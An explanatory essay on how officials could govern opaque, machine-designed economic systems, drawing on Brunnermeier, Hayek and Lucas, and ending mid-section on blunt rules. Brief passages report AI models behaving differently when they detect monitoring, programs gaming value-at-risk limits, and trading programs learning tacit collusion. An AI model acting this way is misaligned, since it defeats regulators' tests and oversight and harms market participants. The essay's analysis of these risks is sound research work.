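# Training economists and policymakers to govern systems that exceed human understanding

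## Why officials may have to govern systems no one fully understands

Governments and central banks steer an economy by setting taxes, interest rates and the rules under which people trade. The officials who make these decisions seldom know in detail how the systems they govern work. They depend on economists, lawyers and engineers, who depend in turn on data and on models, which are simplified mathematical descriptions of how households, firms and banks behave. Computers have done the arithmetic for decades, and more recently they have taken on part of the design. Machine-learning programs, which work out their own rules from data or from trial and error, now trade securities, screen loan applications and search for better taxes and auctions.

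A machine-designed system is a rule, market or model whose details a computer worked out, without any person writing them. Some of these systems are opaque, meaning that people can observe their outputs but cannot explain the reasons for them in human concepts. An official may still have to approve such a system, defend it in public and repair it when it fails. Economists have only fairly recently begun to ask how much that official needs to understand, and what training, institution or advice could supply that understanding, though these questions grow out of older ones.

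### Trusting people who know more

A minister might raise a fuel tax because the treasury expects it to bring in a certain sum. The minister has probably never seen the equations behind that estimate. The treasury economist who ran them may have taken the figure for how drivers would respond from a published study, and the researchers who wrote it relied on a survey by the national statistics office. Nobody in this chain has checked everything, but each step has someone who can check it.

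In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued that this kind of reliance is rational. A layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, even if the layperson could never carry out the inquiry or follow the expert's argument. Someone who insisted on checking everything alone would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs. But Hardwig required that the chain of appeals to experts end with someone who has the evidence. He also conceded that a layperson can usually check an expert only by asking other experts, which lengthens the chain without removing the dependence.

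Whether such a chain can be trusted depends partly on institutions. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the annual gathering of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, calls the result collective understanding, in which each person understands a part and relies on the others for the rest. In his account, this reliance is justified when each part is understood by at least one member of the group and institutions can evaluate performance, detect deviations and impose consequences.

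*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on the legal control of government agencies, starts from the observation that human reasoning is itself opaque. Since nobody can examine an expert's thinking directly, the law requires records, explanations and responses to objections, which other competent people can then challenge.

### An economy nobody grasps whole

Economists have some practice at working with a system that exceeds their understanding, because the economy is one. The best-known statement of this point is Hayek's Nobel lecture in economics, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). He criticized the belief that a government can secure full employment by keeping total spending at the right level, a policy he blamed for the inflation of the time.

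Hayek argued that prices and wages reflect particular facts that each buyer and seller knows, and that no "single brain" can hold them all. Statistics do not solve this problem, because averages can stand in for individual facts only where the elements of a system are interchangeable. A market has what Hayek called organized complexity, in which the result also depends on how the individual elements connect with one another. An economist who lacks the individual facts can make only "pattern predictions" about the general shape of the outcome. Hayek compared this to watching a ball game. A spectator who knows the rules can soon tell which game the players are playing and what sort of moves to expect, but would need to know the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles from moment to moment to predict the result.

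He also warned that researchers can measure only some of what matters in an economy, and that they tend to treat what they can measure as what is important. Policymakers should therefore work like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth, rather than try to shape the result directly, as a craftsman does.

One can accept Hayek's premise and still support some intervention. A rule that makes every bank hold a cushion of capital, for example, also works without knowledge of each loan. In the lecture, Hayek was confident about the general pattern, even with most of the facts missing, because the steps of the reasoning rested on what he called "facts of everyday experience". This point matters more for machine-designed systems. Economists have a fair idea why a shopkeeper raises a price or a worker turns down a job, because they buy, sell and work themselves.

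### People react to the policy

A second difficulty is that the economy responds to the policies used to govern it. Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) against the large statistical models then in use, and economists call it the Lucas critique. Those models captured how people had behaved under past policies. But people's behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes the relationships that economists measured.

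One of his examples concerns an investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new equipment. Take a machine that costs $100, a credit of 10 per cent, and two figures that Lucas used: capital costs a firm 14 per cent a year, and a machine wears out by 15 per cent a year. (The tax on profits does not affect the comparison, so it can be left out.)

With no credit, owning the machine for a year costs $29, because the machine costs the firm $114 including interest and is worth $85 at the end. A permanent credit cuts the price of new machines by a tenth, and therefore the value of used ones. The yearly cost falls to $26.10, a saving of $2.90.

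Now suppose the credit is available only every other year, and firms know this. In a year with the credit, a firm pays $90 and ends with a machine worth $85, so the year costs it $17.60. In a year without the credit, the firm pays $100 and the machine's value falls to $76.50 as the credit returns, so the year costs it $37.50. The year with the credit is therefore $19.90 cheaper, about seven times the saving from a permanent credit.

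Investment in Lucas's model moves in proportion to this cost, so an economist who used the standard method of treating the on-and-off credit as permanent would underestimate the effect of switching it on by a factor of seven. For a more realistic credit, absent for five years on average and then present for one, the factor was about 4.5, and Lucas thought that slower adjustment by firms would reduce it somewhat. The machines and firms are the same in every version, and only the firms' expectations differ.

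Lucas thought economists could still analyze policy by modeling what people want and what constrains them, then working out how they would respond to a new rule. He wrote that this would succeed only where the people and the economists observing them shared a view of what was coming, so a government that wants to forecast its citizens' response has to tell them its plans. This approach suits human beings who can read an announcement and whose aims an economist can guess.

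### What changes with a machine-designed system

Hayek's economy and Lucas's firms were hard to predict, but they were made up of people. The situation may differ in three ways when a computer has found the rule.

The rule may not translate into human concepts. Engineers can record every number that passes through a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, and still have no usable account of why it refused a loan. Asking the system for its reasons is of limited help because, as Brunnermeier points out, the stated reasoning is another output of the model and may not match the computation that produced the decision. There may also be a limit in principle on how well AI can be explained. Suzuki (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that four conditions cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance by the AI, an explanation that people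 can interpret, and complete faithfulness of the explanation to what the AI does. Suzuki concludes that regulators should assume every explanation is incomplete. The minister with the fuel tax never had a complete explanation either. An incomplete one can be enough if it covers what matters to the decision, but someone has to know what that is.

The system may also adapt to the regulator. People do this too, as in the tax credit example, but Brunnermeier expects AI agents (programs that act on someone's behalf) to adjust to an announced policy faster and more thoroughly. He says the Lucas critique then "bites twice": relations estimated from past data break down sooner, and the remedy of modelling aims and constraints also fails, because economists cannot determine an AI agent's aims from its program. Testing is also less reliable, because some AI models in controlled experiments have behaved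 differently when they detected cues that someone was monitoring them. The experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, but they give regulators reason to be less confident in a test passed before release.

Finally, a developer can retrain a model or alter its instructions in far less time than an agency needs to study it, and findings about one version may not hold for the next. The indicators that officials rely on can also become outdated. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) uses the example of the Phillips curve, the relation between unemployment and inflation that central banks have long used as a guide. If machines did most of the work, unemployment would be a poor measure of how close the economy was to its limits, and a central bank might have to track how heavily firms were using their computers and robots.

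A system can have some of these properties without the others. A tax schedule that a computer found and a parliament enacted may be opaque, but it stays fixed until parliament changes it. A trading program that its owner retrains every week could have all three. Brunnermeier presents his scenario as an extreme one worth preparing for, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the dangers.

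Machines could arguably turn out easier to oversee than people. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* points out that investigators can trace the inner workings of an AI system, which they cannot do with an official's brain. If the methods for reading those workings mature, overseers might check the actual reasoning behind a decision, where today they check only the paperwork. The argument depends heavily on that progress, since the methods currently recover only fragments.

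Brunnermeier's slides for the Jackson Hole talk quote a much stronger forecast by the historian Yuval Noah Harari: "Within a decade, no human on the planet will understand the financial system." Taken literally, this is already true, since no single person understands the system now. The forecast becomes alarming if it means that people could no longer understand the system even by pooling what they know, because there would be parts of it that nobody could check.

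### Predicting, explaining and correcting

Part of the trouble with such forecasts is the word "understand", which people use for at least three different abilities.

A supervisor who has watched a lending program for a year may be able to predict which applicants it will refuse. Lucas's critique shows that the ability to predict can be of little use. He praised the forecasting models of his day for their short-term accuracy but held that they could provide no useful information about the effects of a change in policy.

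Explanation means knowing why the system does what it does. People can explain a system without being able to predict it well. Hayek's spectator, for example, can explain every move in the game afterwards but could not have predicted the score.

The third ability is practical. It means predicting what a change will do, noticing when the system has gone wrong, and being able to fix it. People can have this ability without being able to explain the system, at least for a while. Aspirin came on the market in 1899, and doctors learned what it did from clinical observation and statistics. Scientists explained how it works only in 1971, and the explanation did not change how doctors prescribed it. Brunnermeier, who uses this example, says it turned out so well because aspirin's effects are stable and a drug does not adapt, plan or fabricate evidence about itself. Decades of trials would be a much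 poorer guide to a system that does these things.

For officials, the practical ability to intervene in a system matters most, because their job is to change things and answer for the results. Brunnermeier therefore defines understanding relative to a question, which specifies the interventions under which the answer must still hold. Prediction and explanation are useful mainly because they help officials intervene. An official who can neither predict nor explain has to rely on trial and error, and errors in a banking system are expensive.

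### The statement "We Must Act Now"

Economists have begun to acknowledge publicly that their knowledge is falling behind. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a statement titled "We Must Act Now". The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organized it, according to the accompanying announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later the statement had nearly 2,000 signatories, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

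The statement runs to three claims:

1. AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.
2. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Many people could lose their jobs, and people in general could also become much better off.
3. The economics profession, governments and the technology industry should start at once to study what such AI would do to the economy, and to set up rules, incentives and institutions that steer it towards complementing people.

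The statement prescribes no policy. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article for Fortune, described it as neither a policy platform nor a set of predictions, and Axios attributed the breadth of agreement to wording that the organizers kept "tight and vague". The signatories include Paul Krugman, who is on the left, and Tyler Cowen, who is not generally considered to be, as well as the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies building AI. Korinek is on leave from the University of Virginia to lead economic research at Anthropic (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*).

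John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that the signatories were urging policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and thought that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. His objection is close to Hayek's worry, and the third claim is vulnerable to it because it calls for understanding and steering at the same time. Daron Acemoglu, a laureate who signed, replied in effect that AI already has a direction. In his view, the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all mental work, amounts to a plan for pushing people out of meaningful jobs. Korinek argued in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announcement that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI "may give us only a few years".

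Even the measures of how exposed a job is to AI give conflicting results. A week before the statement, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five of them in a post that Lichtenberg summarized. Two track what people use AI for, and the others estimate exposure from expert judgement, ChatGPT's ratings or job advertisements. The results differ most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, the jobs that people most want to flag as at risk.

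## What counts as understanding a system well enough to govern it

Officials need to understand a system well enough to change it safely, and Brunnermeier offers a test for this. By his definition, someone understands a phenomenon, relative to a question, if adding more correct detail to their picture of the world, however much, would not change their answer to that question.

An understanding good enough to govern a system can leave out a great deal. Physicists can describe how water flows without following each molecule, and economists can study how people behave in the aggregate without modelling the 80 billion neurons in each person's brain. But both have to know which details they can safely omit. Economists have learned roughly which details they can omit about people from centuries of experience, but nobody has comparable experience with AI agents.

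### A test that models can fail but never finally pass

The paper gives the formal version in a footnote. A question has three parts:

- *a*, the quantity or relation that one wants to know;
- 𝓘, the set of interventions and changes of regime under which the answer has to remain valid;
- ε, the tolerance, or the largest difference between two answers that one is willing to ignore.

A model M gives understanding for that question if, for every correct refinement M′ of M and every intervention *i* in 𝓘,

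‖*a*(M, *i*) − *a*(M′, *i*)‖ ≤ ε

Here *a*(M, *i*) is the answer from model M under intervention *i*, and M′ is M with correct lower-level detail added.

In a hypothetical small country, the banks will have $52 billion of capital next year, which is the shareholders' money that absorbs their losses. The law requires each bank to have capital worth at least 10 per cent of its loans. A central bank official has noticed that the banks always lend about $8 for every dollar of capital, so she forecasts lending of $416 billion. Her forecast needs to be accurate to within $10 billion.

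A colleague who talks to bankers finds out where the eight comes from. The banks are afraid of breaking the rule by accident, so they hold capital worth 12.5 per cent of their loans, 2.5 percentage points above the minimum. Dividing 52 by 0.125 gives 416, so the extra detail does not change the forecast, and so far the official's simple model passes.

Then the government proposes to raise the requirement to 12.5 per cent. The official's model doesn't include the requirement, so it still gives lending of $416 billion. In the colleague's model, the banks keep their margin and hold 15 per cent, which reduces lending to $347 billion. A third economist points out that the banks would probably sell new shares. If they raised $6 billion, they would have $58 billion of capital and could lend $387 billion.

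| Model | Lending if the requirement stays at 10% | Lending if it rises to 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Eight dollars per dollar of capital | $416 billion | $416 billion |
| Banks keep a margin of 2.5 points | $416 billion | $347 billion |
| Banks keep the margin and sell new shares | $416 billion | $387 billion |

All three models forecast equally well while the rule stays the same, so a good forecasting record cannot show which one to use for the policy. The official understood lending well enough to answer the first question but not the second, although neither her model nor the banks had changed. This is the Lucas critique again, and the definition accounts for it by including the interventions in the question.

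A model fails if a single correct refinement moves its answer by more than ε. To certify that it passes, someone would have to check every correct refinement, including those nobody has thought of. The third economist's model looks best in the table, but perhaps borrowers would move to lenders outside the banking system, or the banks would relabel some of their loans. Brunnermeier accepts that his criterion can show that a model fails but not that it passes. An official who asks whether her agency understands something can learn at most that nobody has yet found a detail that changes the answer. That is much stronger evidence of understanding if capable people have tried hard to find one.

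The amount of error officials can tolerate also matters. If the government only wants to be sure that lending will not collapse, and can accept an error of $100 billion, even the simplest model is good enough, because none of the refinements in the table changes the answer by more than that. Officials can sometimes get back to a question they understand by asking for less precision.

The weak point is probably the set of interventions, because someone has to specify it in advance. The paper discusses economic research on unawareness, which concerns possibilities that are missing from a person's description of a problem, rather than ones the person considers unlikely. A supervisor cannot include a change in 𝓘 if she has not thought of it, so she may be right that she understands the system relative to her question but have asked the wrong question.

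### Understanding that a group holds together

None of the three economists had the whole picture at the start, but their department could have put it together. Brunnermeier defines collective understanding by the same test. A group has collective understanding relative to a question if its members' partial pictures would pass the test when combined by institutions that each member can justifiably trust.

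His example of a group that passed is society in its use of aspirin. The question was what a dose would do for a patient, and patients could rely on the answer because they trusted the scientific institutions that checked it. The M′ of the formula is the explanation John Vane proposed in 1971, that aspirin works by blocking the body's production of prostaglandins. This explanation changed nothing for prescribers, so by this definition society had already understood aspirin for the purpose of prescribing it. The mechanism could matter a good deal for a different question, such as how to design a better painkiller.

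This is clear only in hindsight. Nobody in 1950 could have known that the eventual explanation would not change prescriptions, and people had to rely on trials. The paper gives another reason why trials tell people more about a drug than about an AI agent. A drug has a single route of action, which a finite set of trials can cover, while the range of things an AI agent can do grows with its ability.

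Now suppose that the banks in the invented country hand their lending decisions to a program that nobody can read. No person holds that part of the picture any more. The central bank might still understand lending in the way that doctors understood aspirin, from the outside, if the program responded to a given change in the same way every time. If the program revised its behaviour whenever it detected a new rule, the record of its past responses would be a poor substitute for the missing part, however competent and honest the economists were. (The paper places a machine-checked proof that no mathematician can absorb outside collective understanding for a similar reason, even though the proof is correct.)

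### When only one side understands

An opaque system is a greater problem when it also understands the people trying to govern it. Brunnermeier calls this asymmetric understanding. For a given class of questions, it exists when one party understands how the other will respond to the relevant situations and interventions, but the second party lacks this understanding of the first, and even its best available model is systematically misleading.

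Economists have long studied asymmetric information, which is a milder problem than asymmetric understanding. The seller of a used car may know about a fault that the buyer has missed, but the buyer knows what a fault is and can pay a mechanic to look for one. Under asymmetric understanding, the buyer would lack the concepts to say what to look for.

The paper's main example is a game of the board game Go from March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against the Korean champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. The move's value became clear only later, and it contributed substantially to AlphaGo's victory. Brunnermeier considers both halves of his definition satisfied at that moment, because AlphaGo's valuation of the position was sound and the experts' best picture of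 what it was doing was wrong.

He distinguishes this from thinking further ahead. In the guessing games economists use in experiments, one player may reason a step deeper than another, but both use the same concepts, and the slower player can follow once someone explains the steps. If AlphaGo had only looked further along familiar lines, the experts would have seen the logic as soon as they traced it. Opacity is not enough by itself either. An erratic program may baffle everybody while understanding nothing, and when two trading programs are opaque to each other, neither understands more than the other.

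Once the commentators had worked out why move 37 was good, they could explain it in terms that players use, and AlphaGo no longer had an advantage in understanding that move. The paper also cites evidence that human players became better and more inventive after AlphaGo's success.

The example fits the definition rather loosely. The definition concerns anticipating another party's responses, whereas AlphaGo showed that it could judge a position, and a player can find a strong move without a theory of how Lee Sedol thinks. Go also made it unusually easy for people to catch up, because the rules stayed fixed, the game produced a clear winner, and experts could study one recorded move for as long as they liked. A supervisor studying a trading program that its owner retrains every week would have little beyond the record of its trades.

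### Three other accounts of understanding

Economists have had a simpler standard for decades. In *The methodology of positive economics*, Friedman (1953) argued that we should judge a theory by the precision and scope of its predictions and by how well they fit the facts. He did not think its assumptions had to be realistic, because every useful theory leaves things out. His example was an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict well by assuming he knows the mathematics of angles and collisions, whether or not he does. George Blackford quotes this passage in *Economists Should Stop Defending Milton Friedman’s Pseudo-science* as an example of what he thinks is wrong with Friedman's method.

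If only predictive success under present conditions mattered, the eight-dollar model would be as good as the other two, and economists would often do better to give up theory. Liang (2025) notes that machine-learning programs can now outperform classic economic models at predicting how people bargain, how they choose under uncertainty and what jobs and wages they will have, but offer little insight into why.

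But this is a narrow reading of Friedman, who wanted theories to predict the consequences of changes in circumstances. A rise in the capital requirement is such a change, so on this wider reading the eight-dollar model fails his standard too. The remaining difference is mainly timing. Friedman's test compares a prediction with an outcome, and a government has no outcome to use until it has changed the rule, unless another country has tried something similar. A refinement can expose the error before the rule changes, as the colleague's conversations with bankers did.

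In a 2003 book on causal explanation, the philosopher James Woodward argued that an explanation must do more than predict. It must also enable people to answer questions about what would have happened if someone had intervened to change things. The official cannot get a sensible answer about a higher requirement from the eight-dollar model. She can get one from the colleague's model, and it would be right whenever the banks could not sell new shares. Woodward allowed for this kind of partial success, since in his account a relation can explain something even if it holds under only some interventions.

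Woodward's standard is close to Brunnermeier's, but the two can give different results. Suppose an economist studies increases of the same size in other countries and concludes that lending falls by 7 per cent. That gives $387 billion, which is correct in the invented country, so the estimate answers Woodward's what-if question. But if someone adds only the detail about the banks' margin, the answer drops to $347 billion and recovers only when the detail about new shares is added too. If that half-finished refinement counts as correct, the estimate fails Brunnermeier's test even though it is right. This stricter standard protects officials against models that are right only because their errors happen to cancel. It might also make them discard good evidence, and a sensible agency would presumably keep the estimate and look for the reasons behind it.

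Henk de Regt's 2017 book on scientific understanding makes understanding depend more on the person using the theory. In his view, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with an intelligible theory, and one sign that a theory is intelligible to them is that they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. Suppose two supervisors have the colleague's model. One can tell a minister, without running it, that a higher requirement will reduce lending, and that the fall will be smaller if shareholders are willing to put in more money. The other can only enter numbers in a spreadsheet and read out the result. By de Regt's standard, only the first supervisor understands lending, even though both have the same model.

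Brunnermeier deliberately treats understanding as a property of the model and the question, and leaves out the scientist's skill. That makes sense when the issue is whether an institution has the right model. But skill matters when the facts have changed since morning and someone in a meeting has to notice that the spreadsheet no longer applies. Training can improve this skill even when it doesn't improve the model.

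### Does good control require a model?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seemed to prove that anyone who controls a system well must have a model of it somewhere. If so, we could judge understanding by results and avoid these distinctions. In the paper, a regulator could be anything that acts on a system to keep it steady, such as a control tower or a brain. Regulation was successful if the outcomes had the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how widely they are scattered.

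To prove this, suppose that in some state of the system the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. One could always make the outcomes less scattered by shifting the odds toward one of the actions, so this regulator is not the best possible. All the actions the best regulator might take in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so one can keep a single action for each state and drop the rest. What remains is a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions, which is what Conant and Ashby meant by a model.

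The result is much weaker than the title. It covers only the simplest of the best regulators. According to the paper, others may do equally well without being models, though they are more complicated than they need to be. The paper's definition of a model is also very loose. If the central bank in the invented country gave a clerk a card that read "boom, 12.5 per cent; slump, 10 per cent", and these settings happened to keep lending as steady as possible, the card would count as a model of the banking system because it maps states to actions. The clerk could follow it without knowing what a bank is. Low entropy doesn't mean good results either, because a regulator that caused a credit crunch every year without fail would score perfectly.

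In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth called the title and summary of the original Good Regulator Theorem paper possibly the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. Thobani (2024) reached a similar verdict in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* and identified the missing requirement that a real model make predictions about the system in a form the agent can use. The clerk's card does not meet this requirement because it contains no predictions.

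Later work has rescued parts of the idea. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. But these beliefs may be trivial. Even a doorstop can be interpreted as having a single belief that never changes. A supervisor therefore cannot use the theorem to determine whether a regulator with a good record has anything worth calling understanding.

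A stronger result applies to agents that can pursue many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that can handle any goal made up of at most *n* steps, with a success rate that falls short of the best possible by no more than a fraction δ. They showed how to recover from its choices the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The method is to offer the agent two goals that it cannot both pursue. Its choice reveals which one it has the better chance of achieving, and enough of these choices pin down the odds, with an error of at most

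√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an agent handles goals of up to 51 steps with at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate, the estimate recovered from it of a 50 per cent probability is off by at most about 11 percentage points. The error is smaller for agents that can handle longer goals. Nobody can recover such a model from an agent that is only good at achieving immediate results. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and act partly at random.

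So a long record of success at varied, multi-step tasks is some evidence of a model, unlike the clerk's success at one repeated task. For an official, this evidence has two large limitations. The proof by Richens and colleagues assumes surroundings whose odds never change, but banks respond to their supervisor. Its guarantee is also weakest for rare events. For an event with a 1 per cent chance, the same agent's error could be as large as 2 percentage points. Banking crises are rare, so a supervisor could do well for many ordinary years without having learned anything about them.

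### Intellectual debt

Most of these standards assess one model at one time. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain drew attention to the combined effect of many such cases. In 2019 he used the term "intellectual debt" for the gap in understanding that remains when people adopt something that works before they know why it works. Adopting it can still be well worthwhile, and someone may find the explanation later, as Vane did with aspirin. Zittrain worried that machine learning makes it very easy to accumulate such debts, and that systems nobody can explain then begin to depend on one another.

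If one bank in the invented country uses a lending program that works for unknown reasons, the gap in understanding is small. Suppose that ten banks adopt similar programs, an insurer sets its prices based on their decisions, and the central bank trains its own forecasting program on the results. Each program may have passed its own tests, but if lending suddenly dried up, investigators would have no theory of how any of the programs worked to help them trace how the failure spread.

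Finance has always used models with doubtful assumptions, but users of older tools such as the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options can at least list the assumptions that might fail. In *The end of theory?*, Svetlova and Arnoldi (2026) contrast Black-Scholes and similar tools with machine learning models, which they describe as largely agnostic to established financial theory. They argue that machine learning models produce both knowledge and ignorance in a different way from the older tools.

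### Reasons that the public can assess

An official could meet every standard so far and still govern badly if nobody else could tell why she made her decisions. Many political philosophers hold that those who use public power owe the people under it a justification. John Rawls argued that on fundamental political questions this justification must rest on reasons that citizens with different outlooks could reasonably accept. In 2016, John Danaher applied a related argument to algorithms, warning that government by systems whose workings citizens cannot follow or contest would lose legitimacy even if it produced good results. Kate Vredenburgh has since defended a right to explanation on more practical grounds, arguing that people need to know how an institution's rules work to plan their lives and challenge mistakes.

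A higher capital requirement makes bank failures rarer but some loans harder to get. The government can explain that trade-off to a small business owner who has just lost a credit line, and the owner can dispute it. Now suppose a program recommends a requirement of 13.7 per cent, and its recommendations have an excellent record. That gives citizens some reason to accept the figure, and they could check the record, much as patients rely on the results of drug trials. But the record shows only that the program is good at achieving the goals its designers set. If they gave great weight to avoiding failures and little to small firms, the owner's objection is to that choice, which can't be inferred from the recommended figure.

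This suggests that officials could meet the demand without explaining every figure, by publishing and defending the program's objective, the limits they set on it and the tests it had to pass. That would settle much of the argument over a rule that applies to all banks. It would do less for a borrower whom an opaque program has turned down, since she wants to know what happened in her own case.

### Are people any easier to understand?

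All of this may hold machines to a standard that people have never met. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, his slides for the same Jackson Hole session, the economist Raghuram Rajan asked whether humans are really easier to explain than AI and less prone to misalignment (pursuing aims other than the ones they were given). He observed that the world and the people in it are complicated enough already, and that AI does not obviously make the problem different in kind.

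He also listed the ways finance handles these problems today, almost none of which require knowing what a trader is thinking. Lenders and regulators guard against opacity by asking for capital, collateral and margins, which are deposits that cover possible losses. They address misaligned aims by making people risk their own money and putting supervisors over them. They limit size and borrowing, and encourage competition and diversity, to guard against parties who know far more than everyone else.

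The paper does not answer the objection directly, but a reply can be drawn from it. An employer may not know how hard a trader works or what she has heard, but does know roughly how people in her position make decisions. An AI agent's decision rule is itself hidden. An employer can also interpret the results of auditing a trader, which is much harder when the decision does not translate into human concepts. Finally, the threat of losing her job or being prosecuted can deter a trader from breaking a limit, but it does not deter a program, which responds only to its objective, training, constraints and information.

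Brunnermeier illustrates the last point with a program instructed to earn the highest return while keeping "value at risk" low. This common measure estimates a loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed, but does not show how large those rare losses would be. Without intending to deceive, the program may find strategies that look safe by this measure while building up the risk of an enormous loss. Human traders have gamed the measure in the same way, however, and the paper's list of rogue traders includes Nick Leeson, who brought down Barings bank in 1995 despite the prospect of punishment.

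Rajan also doubted that the contest would be between humans and AI, since both sides will probably be people with AI tools, and he pointed to research that may make the systems easier to explain and align. The paper argues that market participants would keep their advantage even if the central bank had its own AI, mainly because the central bank's speeches, minutes and history are all available as training data, while the central bank does not have the same access to the market's programs. That is plausible under today's disclosure rules, but governments can change those rules.

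The objection shows that opacity alone doesn't make a system ungovernable. How well the existing remedies apply to programs depends on how each one works. Having its own money at risk affects the firm that deploys a program but not the program, and supervision loses much of its value if the supervisor can't interpret what she sees. Capital is the most robust remedy. In the invented country, it would absorb the loss on a bad loan whether a person or a program had made the loan, and whether or not anyone could explain the decision. To predict how a higher capital requirement would affect lending, the central bank would still need to know how the lenders would respond, and its long experience of bankers would be of limited help with a program.

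## A plan for central banks that cannot read their markets

Central banks depend on traders to carry out their policy. A central bank sets the interest rate on very short loans, but many families and firms borrow for years at a time, at rates that depend on the bond market. Brunnermeier describes monetary policy as a way of recruiting bond traders. The central bank explains how it will respond to the economy, and traders then move long-term rates by buying and selling bonds. The central bank also learns from their trades, because traders know things about the economy that it does not.

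The policy half of his paper is a plan for what to do if AI agents come to anticipate the central bank much better than it can anticipate them.

### What a central bank learns from prices

Suppose the yield on the invented country's two-year government bonds (the annual return a buyer gets) rises by 0.4 percentage points one morning. The central bank knows from experience that traders demand half a point more yield for each extra point of inflation they expect, so it can infer that they now expect 0.8 points more inflation.

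Now suppose that programs do most of the trading, and nobody knows how they turn news about inflation into orders. If their trading could raise yields by anything from 0.2 to 2 points for each point of inflation, a 0.4-point rise in yields could mean 2 points more inflation or only 0.2. Or the rise may have had nothing to do with inflation. Brunnermeier argues that the information may still be in the price, but nobody can extract it.

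The central bank's own statements make this harder. If the governor gave a gloomy speech about inflation the evening before, part of the rise reflects how traders interpreted the speech, and a central bank that treats that part as fresh evidence is relying on its own opinion. Economists call this the hall-of-mirrors problem. To correct for it, the bank needs to know how traders interpret speeches, and it would no longer know how the programs do. It would still have surveys and official statistics, but these usually arrive later than prices.

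### Programs that learn not to compete

Prices also carry less information when traders stop competing. Suppose a share is worth $12 more than its price, only two traders know this, and each 1,000 shares they buy raises the price they both pay by $1. If they compete, each does best to buy 4,000 shares. The price rises by $8, and each earns $4 a share, or $16,000. If both bought only 3,000 shares, the price would rise by $6 and each would earn $18,000. But a trader who bought 4,500 while the other stuck to 3,000 would earn $20,250, so restraint is hard to sustain without an agreement or a threat.

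Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that programs can learn this restraint by themselves. They built a theoretical model of a market with a few well-informed speculators, then ran simulations in which learning programs replaced the speculators. Yang (2025), in a discussion of the paper, explained that the programs used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error, to play an endlessly repeated version of the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 trading game. In Kyle's game, informed traders place orders alongside people who trade for unrelated reasons, and the price responds to the total.

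In slides on the work, Dou and colleagues give the problem that each program has to solve:

V(*s*) = max over *x* of { E[*u* | *s*, *x*] + ρ E[V(*s*′) | *s*, *x*] }

Here *s* is the situation, *x* is the size of the order, *u* is the immediate profit, *s*′ is the next situation and ρ is the weight on future profits. Each program starts with no model of the market and learns from experience what each order is worth. The formula includes no instruction to cooperate, but the programs settled on profits above the competitive level, without any agreement, communication or intent.

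In a 2023 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues traced this to two mechanisms. The first is the threat of punishment. When the price moves more than usual, a program goes back to trading aggressively, which makes cheating expensive. In the example, a cheat gains $2,250 once and then loses $2,000 in every later round, so cheating doesn't pay for anyone who values a dollar of profit in the next round at more than about 53 cents in this one. The second is biased learning. If a program happens to try large orders at unlucky moments, it may rate them too low and stop trying them. When all the programs underrate large orders, they all trade too cautiously, even without a threat of punishment.

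With competition, the price in the example covers two-thirds of the $12 gap. An observer who assumed competition and saw a rise of $6 would therefore value the traders' news at $9 instead of $12. Goldstein described a more alarming possibility at the European Central Bank's annual conference, where he said that algorithms can also coordinate on a path of prices that creates a bubble and then a crash (CNA, *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet*, July 2026).

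In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion", asking how there could be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. A court might well ask the same, so Brunnermeier suggests reversing the burden of proof and making firms liable for outcomes. He also suggests that exchanges match orders in batches, at random times, and publish less detailed data, so that programs could not easily identify and punish a cheat. These changes to exchanges would probably do little about biased learning, which involves no punishment. Liability for outcomes would cover it, but would also penalize firms whose programs had merely learned badly.

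### Blunt rules and lotteries

Over the past two decades, regulators have tried to make their rules more efficient by making them more detailed. Brunnermeier thinks this is a losing strategy against a cleverer opponent, who can exploit every detail, so he proposes simple, strict rules instead.

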